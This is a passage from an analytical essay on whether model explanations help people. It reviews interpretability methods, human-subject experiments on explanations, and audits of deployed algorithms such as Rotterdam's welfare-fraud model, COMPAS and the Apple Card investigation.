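- Agreement: the scores correctly predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the thing they describe.
- Validity: the change is of a kind that the model met in training.

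Guide Labs trained the model to fill in randomly masked tokens, so that deleting a word would be a valid test because the training data also had missing words. But the scores for individual words come from Integrated Gradients, which needn't match the effect of masking a word, just as it didn't match occlusion in the two-feature credit example. Integrated Gradients also evaluates the model on blends of the mask and the word, which don't appear in training. Masking the word and rerunning the model is a more direct test.

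A concept's stated contribution to a score agrees exactly with the effect of deleting it, at least in the last step of Steerling-8B. Just before the output, the model splits its internal state into 33,732 named concepts, about three times as many unnamed ones, and a remainder. Each token's score is the sum of their contributions. Suppose "Refuse" scores 4.0, with 1.5 from a concept named "credit risk", 0.5 from other named concepts, 1.6 from unnamed ones and 0.4 from the remainder. Deleting the "credit risk" term lowers the score by exactly 1.5. The sum doesn't explain why earlier layers activated that concept, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

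The concepts account for about 89% of the output by the researchers' measure, but this includes the unnamed ones. In a blind test of only 34 concepts, people rated how well each name fitted a list of typical words. The names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names written by other people.

The project also shows why validity matters. Adding a concept to the model's internal state should make the model write about that concept. After the main training run, which hadn't included such changes, this failed at every strength for about a third of the less common concepts. After further training with these changes, the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

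How much interpretability lowers performance is hard to isolate. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six models of similar size ranged from 48.2% to 67.3% and averaged about 58%. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with about 45% for five other models. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so interpretability probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In controlled comparisons of smaller models, Madsen and colleagues found that the concept layer had a small effect that didn't grow with scale. They kept the remainder that concepts didn't explain because removing it made the model noticeably less capable.

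Tracing outputs to training text is the weakest of Steerling-8B's explanations. It retrieves similar passages, and Madsen and colleagues state that they don't claim those passages caused the output.

### What a lender can find out

"Nobody knows why it said that" is largely true of a large language model if it means that nobody can fully explain how the model produced its answer. A credit model based on boosted trees is also too complex to read, but the lender can calculate its SHAP scores, find every cutoff it uses for a feature and retrain it without a particular borrower's data. Comparable work on a large language model is either impossible at present or far too expensive.

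The statement is false for many narrower questions. To find out whether an applicant's postcode affects the answer, the lender can take two versions of the application that differ only in postcode and run each many times, because the output varies. Six refusals out of ten for one postcode and four out of ten for the other could easily be chance, but 600 and 400 out of 1,000 could not. Repeating the comparison on other applications would show whether the effect is general. None of this requires the model's weights or training data, so a lender can do it with a rented model.

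The lender still has to think of testing the postcode. It can test each of a credit model's 23 features in turn, but nobody can list everything in a letter that might affect a language model, such as spelling, tone or a first name. A lender that wants reasons it can check could use the language model only to copy figures from documents into a form, and calculate the risk score with a credit model. Staff could then compare the form with the documents.

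## Experiments with people who are given explanations

A faithful explanation is of little use if the person reading it draws the wrong conclusion. To test this, researchers show people a model's predictions, with or without explanations, and compare their decisions. Ideally, people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers call following a wrong prediction over-reliance. An explanation that only makes people agree with the model more often will look helpful in any experiment where the model is usually right, so a good test has to include some of the model's mistakes.

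### Understanding a model without catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula, which in its simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions for ordinary flats were the same in every version, so differences in the workers' behaviour came from the presentation.

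People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict, by about 0.9 standard deviations, judging by the published test statistics. They understood the model by Selbst and Barocas's minimum test. But they didn't follow it more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although everyone would have done better on ordinary flats by accepting the model's predictions.

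The last flat in the first experiment was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the model's formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The difference was about 0.3 in a second experiment that used prices closer to the American average.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the price, by almost 0.4 standard deviations, when they saw no warning, but it made no significant difference when they saw one. A lender might therefore gain more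 by flagging unusual applications, and by having staff record their own view first, than by showing staff how the model works.

The researchers had designed the misleading test case by reading the formula and noticing how much weight it gave to bathrooms. The readable model did help them find a fault, but they were looking for one and had plenty of time. This is better evidence for Rudin's argument that readable models help developers than for the hope that staff will catch errors while working through many cases.

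### Experts shown a faulty model

People trained in machine learning can also miss the faults. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, altered a set of American census records, trained models to predict income from them, and asked 11 data scientists at a large technology company to examine the results. Each used either SHAP plots or the curves of a generalised additive model, the type of interpretable model that includes the EBM.

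One alteration set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed. One participant saw the jump and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one of the 11 noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three different names. On average, participants identified about two and a half of six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

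Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct plots, but rated it about as ready to deploy. Across both groups, about two-thirds leaned towards deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant.

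People read the additive model's plots more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's, and they were more sceptical of the model when the plots were nonsense. Respondents with more experience of machine learning were less willing to deploy the model.

No group in either part worked without an explanation tool, so the study can't show whether the tools helped or hindered compared with looking at the data alone. It does show that people can run SHAP without understanding its output, so a lender whose analysts have produced the plots may still have missed an obvious fault.

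Clinicians have also followed a bad model whose explanations pointed to the problem. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave clinicians in 13 American states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

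The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Deliberately biased models made the clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not help them regain the lost accuracy, even when the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

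One possible reason is that heatmaps often highlight irrelevant areas even when the model doesn't use them, as Adebayo and colleagues found, so a bright patch over a bone might not have looked alarming. Whatever the reason, the result seriously weakens the argument that doctors can use post-hoc explanations to guard against a model's errors.

### When explanations have helped

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a clear benefit, but all the diagnostic advice in the study was correct. Anything that persuaded people to accept the advice, including a false explanation, would have raised their accuracy.

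In other studies, most of the benefit came from the prediction rather than the explanation. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also had SmoothGrad heatmaps. The last increase was small enough to be due to chance. In another experiment, with 118 non-experts, counterfactual explanations scored higher than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those scores reflect how people feel about an explanation, and they can improve without people's decisions improving.

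The result of a single experiment may depend on the task, so it helps to combine many experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines studies of generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract results from 420 papers.

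| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments with explanations against those without | No significant difference | Larger gain over people alone |

People usually do better with an AI's help, but the two together tend to do worse than the better of them alone. In one experiment in the 2024 analysis, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. Explanations may not make up for a lack of that skill.

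The 2026 analysis has a more encouraging result on explanations, but it comes from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. The analysis also left out simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are a better guide to credit scoring.

Explanations may help when people also learn the right answer after each case, an effect the average in the 2024 analysis could hide. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked the analysis's 74 papers for this kind of feedback and found that only ten included experiments with it. When people received both explanations and feedback, the human–AI combination beat the better of the human and the AI alone by 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. With explanations but no feedback, it fell short by 0.31, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. In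 experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This makes sense, since people can't learn which explanations accompany wrong predictions if they never find out which predictions were wrong. But only 24 of the 370 effect sizes came from experiments with both, and none of the experiments randomly varied the feedback. Berger and colleagues accept that answering the question will require experiments that do.

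If they are right, lending is a bad setting for explanations, because feedback on approved loans can take up to two years and refused applicants provide none. The lender could train staff on old applications with known outcomes. These would have to include unusual cases and model errors, because participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study had practised on ten ordinary flats with their real prices, and an unusual flat still misled them.

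### Trust and the intention to appeal

Explanations have a more consistent effect on how people feel about decisions made about them. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

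On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 if they read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 if they read how it had reached its recommendation. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanation and trust.

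The press release presents these results as good news for courts, but it includes no information on whether the imagined ruling was sound. The explanation spared people a pointless appeal if the ruling was sound, but made an error more likely to stand if it wasn't.

Some invented numbers show why a fall in appeals can't distinguish the two. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 200 are wrong, and half of the people affected appeal:

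| | Appeals against the 800 sound rulings | Appeals against the 200 wrong rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Explanation that reassures everyone | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Explanation that helps people spot errors | 240 | 160 | 400 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a fifth, but the reassuring one leaves 120 wrong rulings unchallenged and the informative one leaves 40. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give some participants a sound ruling and others a flawed one, then check whether the explanation made people with flawed rulings *more* likely to appeal. Jabbour and colleagues applied the same logic by including biased models.

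Trust arguably has value of its own. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* gives two reasons for letting people contest a ruling: it corrects errors, and it respects their dignity. Even a person who loses a case fairly is better off knowing why. But the Dublin results would look the same if the explanations had been plausible and false, and deceiving people about a ruling does not respect them.

An accurate explanation of how an AI system works may not be enough for someone who receives an unfavorable decision. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that people also need to know the purpose and values behind a system to judge whether its decision is acceptable.

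### People with something at stake

The Dublin participants only imagined a ruling and said whether they would appeal. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid their participants a flat fee, so they lost nothing by accepting an absurd price. It is hard to know which way the lack of real stakes biases the results. Someone facing prison or the loss of a home has a strong reason to study an explanation closely, but may also be frightened, short of money or up against a deadline.

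Some evidence comes from real courts, though without AI. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* covers 189 defendants in Dutch criminal cases. Those who felt more fairly treated trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the outcome. A one-standard-deviation difference in perceived fairness went with a difference of 0.45 in the intention to protest. The link between feeling respected and accepting a decision therefore appears in real cases as well as imagined ones. The study didn't vary the explanations defendants received, and it can't show that an explanation of an AI system would have the same effect. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) warns that the use of AI in British justice is growing faster than independent evidence about its effects on people.

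Laboratory tasks also remove the advantage real applicants have of knowing their own circumstances. The refused homeowner could recognise from an explanation that a debt on the file belonged to somebody else, but no participant in these experiments could. Experiments with strangers' cases may therefore underestimate how often explanations expose factual mistakes, and they provide little evidence about whether explanations expose bad rules.

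Professionals may also use a model for much longer than participants do. The typical experiment that Berger and colleagues examined had a single session, no practice and about 30 cases. A loan officer might handle that many cases in a few days and continue for years, long enough to learn a model's weaknesses or to stop reading the explanations.

A lender could collect better evidence from its own refusals. It could add specific reasons and a copy of the applicant's record to a random half of its refusal letters, and have independent reviewers recheck a sample of refusals from each half. It could then compare how many applicants in each half complained and how many got a wrong refusal corrected.

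## What analysis of deployed models has found

Researchers, journalists and a regulator have examined several models that organisations had used, or planned to use, on real people. The access they had largely determined what they could find out.

| System | What the analysts had | Analysis that revealed a problem |
|---|---|---|
| American health-risk score | Inputs, scores, target and health records | Comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score |
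| Pneumonia model | Training records and several models | Reading a simple model's rules |
| COVID-19 X-ray models | Versions they built themselves | Testing on new datasets, then attribution |
| Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model | Model, code and training inputs, but no outcomes | Changing one fact for everybody and rerunning the model |
| Amsterdam's welfare model | Model, and error counts from the city | Comparing error rates between groups |
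| COMPAS | Scores and criminal records | Comparing error rates between groups |
| Apple Card | The bank's lending data and records | None: a comparison of men and women found no unlawful discrimination |

### A health score that predicted cost

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, outputs and target for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, and their later diagnoses, test results and costs. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for the extra care and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

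At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The model didn't use race. The gap arose because the developer had trained the model to predict medical costs as a proxy for illness. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because of poorer access to care and less trust in doctors.

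The score was fair as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Feature attribution probably would not have revealed the problem either. It could have correctly shown which diagnoses and past bills raised a patient's score without showing that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and looked at the 3% of patients each one ranked highest:

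| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Retraining the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The study's best-known estimate, from its abstract, is that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that replaces healthier white patients with sicker Black patients based on their actual health, which can't be known in advance, so the retrained models are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

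Doctors corrected little of the bias in the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised that share to 26.9%.

The hospital could have made this comparison earlier because it already held the health records. The developer had diagnosis codes among its inputs and could at least have counted each patient's recorded illnesses. The industry's usual tests would not have helped. The Society of Actuaries, for example, judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Testers who accept the developer's target can therefore miss a serious fault.

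### A dangerous rule that doctors could read

The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk was never used to decide anyone's treatment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers caught the problem in the 1990s while choosing a model for a clinical trial, which would have tested whether predictions could help doctors decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, when a patient who died was paired with one who survived, they gave the patient who died the higher risk in 86% of pairs, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

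One rule in a less accurate but readable rule-based model linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The researchers realised that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might be wrong. For example, if pregnant women, like the asthma patients, had received especially aggressive treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home.

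Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, a close relative of the EBM, on 14,199 patients from the same project. Its curves showed a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients had sought care earlier. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* confirms that the rules from the 1990s had not included chest pain. So the researchers had been right to suspect other dangerous patterns in the data, although nobody has shown that the original networks learned them.

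The curves also revealed a quirk in how the dataset recorded heart rate. The value was 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because 0 stood for any rate from 40 to 120.

This is the best real example of Rudin's argument, particularly because the readable model ranked 85.8% of pairs correctly, against 84.9% for the best black box in the comparison. But noticing the fault required medical knowledge, and the right answer couldn't be learned from the data, because hospitals had treated most of the asthma patients intensively. Caruana and colleagues suggest that experts either delete the asthma term or redraw it to show a higher risk.

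### X-ray models that failed on new data

Early in the pandemic, dozens of studies described models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that recent systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. These included markings on the image, like the word "portable" in Rudin's example. If most of the COVID-19 images in a training set come from one hospital and most of the others from elsewhere, a model can predict the diagnosis just from a marking that identifies the hospital.

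The researchers built a model typical of the published ones and made small changes to it to produce hundreds of variants. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they first saw the models' accuracy fall on new datasets and then set out to identify the shortcuts. Attribution therefore helped diagnose a fault that an ordinary accuracy test had already revealed. The accuracy test is also the stronger evidence, since Adebayo and colleagues showed that heatmaps can highlight a text tag that a model ignores.

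Developers could have run the same test before publishing if they had been able to get X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. It is unclear whether their failure to do so harmed any patients. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts* reports that several hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent.

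### Rotterdam's fraud scores

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the benefit rules, deliberately or by mistake. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year, sometimes by searching their homes. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 features, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

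Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code through public-records requests. Rotterdam refused to release the training data but accidentally included them in the source code of some charts. The journalists could then run what-if tests on a large scale. They made two copies of the data, changed one fact for everybody in each copy, and compared how many people the model placed in the highest-risk group:

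- With poor Dutch, people were 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as with good Dutch.
- As women, they were 1.25 times as likely as when they were men.
- As migrant mothers, they were more than five times as likely as when they were single Dutch men.

Comparing real groups overstated the effect of parenthood and understated the effect of sex. Parents' share of the high-risk group was 1.7 times their share of the data, but making everyone a parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap for parents therefore came from other facts about them. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the real data, but almost 0.02 higher when only sex changed.

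Some of the altered cases were unrealistic, such as people over 60 with young children. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial data designed to resemble the training records and got mostly similar results.

Rotterdam did not give them the outcomes of past investigations, so they couldn't check whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others. Young people, for example, got higher scores and may really have broken the rules more often, but the training data included too few of them to establish that. Age was by far the model's most important feature, yet only 52 people in the data were under 27. A representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880.

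The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. In a random sample, investigators had found violations in about 21% of cases. If that rate was the evaluation's baseline, the model would have raised it to about 32%. An AI ethicist consulted by Lighthouse Reports called the model "essentially random guessing", which is too harsh on this reading. Still, about two out of three people it flagged for investigation would have broken no rule.

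Rotterdam could easily have run these tests, since it had the model, the data and the outcomes. Its code even contained a test for overrepresented groups, though the city said it had not used the test. Some of the problems were visible without any tests. In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. The city paused the model that year. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that closely examining the model's categories in light of Dutch welfare history would have revealed its biases before the city started using it.

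### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was an explainable boosting machine (EBM) with 15 features that scored new welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. The city excluded sex, nationality and age. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators checked the flagged cases, but the results had no consequences for the applicants.

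Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Smart Check wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The city had chosen this measure of fairness in advance because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations equally. By a different measure, the model did worse for Dutch applicants. Among those it flagged, about 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly.

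Amsterdam reweighted the training records for Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications. This removed most of the gap it was targeting but widened the gap between parents and other applicants. The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Smart Check flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. Its bias had also reversed, making it more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Amsterdam ended the trial that November. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city estimated the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

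Although the model was interpretable, nobody has explained why its errors shifted from one group to another. Its curves can't show this, because the shift also depends on who applied and what investigators found. Lighthouse Reports could explain only why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the city had probably set its threshold too low.

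Chance may have contributed to the reversal. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a sixth of all applicants, a 22% gap between women and men would be just within the range that chance can produce. If it wrongly flagged a quarter, the same gap would be harder to attribute to chance.

Amsterdam also compared the model with its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the model's trial. When the city dropped the model, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased.

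The research institute TNO found that a welfare algorithm in the Dutch municipality of Nissewaard gave different results for the same input, according to a ministerial answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. TNO also found it hard to check whether the supplier had met the transparency requirements. Explaining one output of such a system would be of little use to a welfare recipient, because the next run might return a different result. Kroll would call this bad engineering rather than inscrutability. Nissewaard stopped using the algorithm.

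### COMPAS and its secret formula

The news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS without access to the software. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's journalists obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 cases found mismatches in about 4%. For 7,214 people scored before trial, the journalists had enough data to see whether police arrested them again within two years. The journalists counted a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest.

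| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the middle rows. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected this conclusion, and its defenders point to the last row, which shows that a medium or high score indicated nearly the same likelihood of rearrest for both groups. Both sides can be right, because the groups' different arrest rates create a trade-off like the one Kleinberg and colleagues proved. Those rates may partly reflect where police patrol.

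A separate dispute concerns what the score uses. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe derives its scores from 137 questions. The company told the journalists that the formula includes education and employment, but it kept the calculation secret. ProPublica tried to isolate the role of race with a regression and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same sex and similar age, with the same criminal history and later arrests.

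ProPublica's regression doesn't show that COMPAS uses race, even indirectly. It sorted people into three age bands. If the score falls steadily with age, and Black defendants are younger on average within each band, part of the effect of age will look like an effect of race. The regression also left out education and employment. Other researchers have criticised ProPublica's statistics. Outsiders still can't settle the matter because they can't rerun the software with one answer changed, as Northpointe could.

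Northpointe's 2009 validation study had already found that COMPAS correctly ranked 69% of pairs of white defendants by risk and 67% of pairs of Black defendants. But ranking accuracy doesn't show whether a group's errors are mostly false alarms or missed offenders. Counting those errors takes only a simple table, and ProPublica copied the method from a 2006 study of 532 men on a work-release programme. That study used a different risk score and found that 42.7% of African Americans and 27.7% of white men were wrongly classified as high-risk. It recommended that prisons check their own scores in the same way. Northpointe and its customers could therefore have made this comparison years before ProPublica did.

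### Apple Card and a bank that could explain

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed a "black box" algorithm, and a customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. New York's financial regulator then investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the lending decisions.

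The New York State Department of Financial Services ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 applicants for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and it found no unlawful discrimination. The department also asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department. The bank did so in every case, naming factors such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments. Spouses who shared finances often had different credit records, for example because only one was named on the mortgage.

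So the staff answering customers' questions couldn't explain the bank's decisions, though the bank itself could. The department blamed poor preparation and pressure to launch the card on time. The homeowner's lender may also have reasons on file that its staff can't see.

The finding on discrimination is harder to assess. The department published neither the regression's coefficients nor a full list of the factors it included. Comparing applicants with equivalent credit records also can't detect a disadvantage already in those records, and the department warns that credit scores can reflect past discrimination. A similar comparison of patients with equal medical costs would probably have found no bias in the hospital's health score. The Apple Card result is good evidence that the bank didn't apply a harsher standard to women, but weaker evidence that its standard was fair.

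After the complaints, Apple and the bank also started a programme that gives some refused applicants steps to take, such as reducing card debt, and promises approval if they complete them. More than 70,000 people had joined by March 2021, and nearly 5,000 of them had been approved.

### Why the public knows about these models

These cases can't show how often deployed models are faulty. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and focused on Rotterdam because it was the only city to disclose so much, not because its system was unusual. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. An organisation that keeps poor records or refuses every request is less likely to be studied, and its models may be worse.

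Journalists and academics also have more reason to publish a scandal than a clean result, though some reassuring findings do become public. ProPublica cites a 2016 study by Skeem and Lowenkamp of about 34,000 federal offenders, which found higher average risk scores for Black offenders but concluded that bias was not the cause. New York's regulator regularly examines the lending of all the state's chartered banks, so outsiders probably never see many other results, both good and bad.

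The same selection affects which methods look useful. Comparing groups found more of the problems here than any other analysis, but it also requires the least access from outsiders. Attribution played a major part only in the X-ray case. It may be more useful inside companies, where a developer who uses SHAP to find a bad feature before launch can remove it and has little reason to tell anyone.

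## What records show about whether organisations run these analyses

Interviews, official audits and a disclosure law in New York City cover a wider range of organisations than the cases that journalists and researchers have investigated. But when an organisation has published no tests of its model, there are three possibilities:

- It did not test the model.
- It tested the model and kept the results private.
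- It could not test the model, for example because a vendor controls the software.

If organisations that use opacity as an excuse had run these analyses privately, that would count against the claim that they usually have not run them. If a vendor made testing impossible, the claim would still be true, but the organisation might be less to blame.

### Who sees explanations inside companies

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation tools. The other 30 or so, from about 20 organisations, described how their organisations had used such tools.

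Feature attribution, usually with Shapley values, was the most common kind of explanation, and engineers were the most common audience. Of the eight uses the paper lists, five served engineers, three served loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators, and none served the people the models assessed.

One organisation in the study helped financial institutions explain their credit models. Before a model's launch, risk analysts reviewed its Shapley scores to check that it relied on the features a person would use. Customer support staff could also use the scores to answer questions, for example by saying "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Applicants didn't see the scores, so someone refused credit without an explanation can't conclude that the lender never produced one.

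Organisations kept explanations internal because the explanations often conflicted with experts' judgement, realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and some explanations could reveal private data. Some organisations treated explaining models as a formality.

Other analyses were much rarer. More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions for finding the training records behind a prediction, but only one had deployed them. An insurer that wanted to show customers which past drivers had affected their premiums found the calculation too slow. The calculation also kept returning the same few unusual drivers for every customer. Nobody in the study reported deploying a global explanation of a whole model.

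These interviews can't show what proportion of organisations run such analyses, because the researchers chose one group for not using explanation tools and the other to discuss using them. Most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they may have been unusually careful. The study is also from 2019, before companies widely used large language models.

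### How banks check their models

Data scientists in finance told Bhatt and colleagues that regulation required every machine-learning model to pass an internal audit before use. Risk and legal teams review the work of the people who built the model. The American guidance they cited, known as SR 11-7, has three main parts:

- Conceptual soundness: whether the model's design makes sense for its purpose.
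- Ongoing monitoring: whether the model still works as conditions change, including how it compares with alternatives.
- Outcomes analysis: whether its predictions came true, including tests on past data.

Suppose a model gave 1,000 borrowers an average risk of 20%, and 270 of them fell behind. If the risk estimates were right, chance would rarely produce more than about 225, so the bank would know that the model was underestimating risk, even without understanding the model's calculations. Financial institutions also wanted to make small changes to a model's inputs and look for unexpectedly large changes in its output, as in the what-if tests that Felten described.

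This is good evidence against a sweeping claim that organisations with complex models haven't tested them. Banks have little reason to publish their validation files, so an outsider could easily mistake private testing for no testing. Goldman Sachs, for example, could explain its Apple Card decisions even though its customer service staff couldn't. Wells Fargo's researchers have published their method for choosing refusal reasons, though that doesn't prove the bank uses it.

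A bank can pass a test of predictive accuracy without comparing approval rates between groups. Its tests on past loans also exclude the applicants it refused. In the interviews, data scientists described the rules, but their accounts don't establish how thoroughly each bank followed them.

Regulators have accused some companies of failing to run basic tests. In 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the attorney general of Massachusetts, which included that it had failed to test its lending models for disparate impact. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters without first testing its accuracy. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

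Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations after a trial. Regulators also pursue cases where they suspect wrongdoing, so even a long list of settlements wouldn't show how many companies skip these tests.

### Dutch government algorithms

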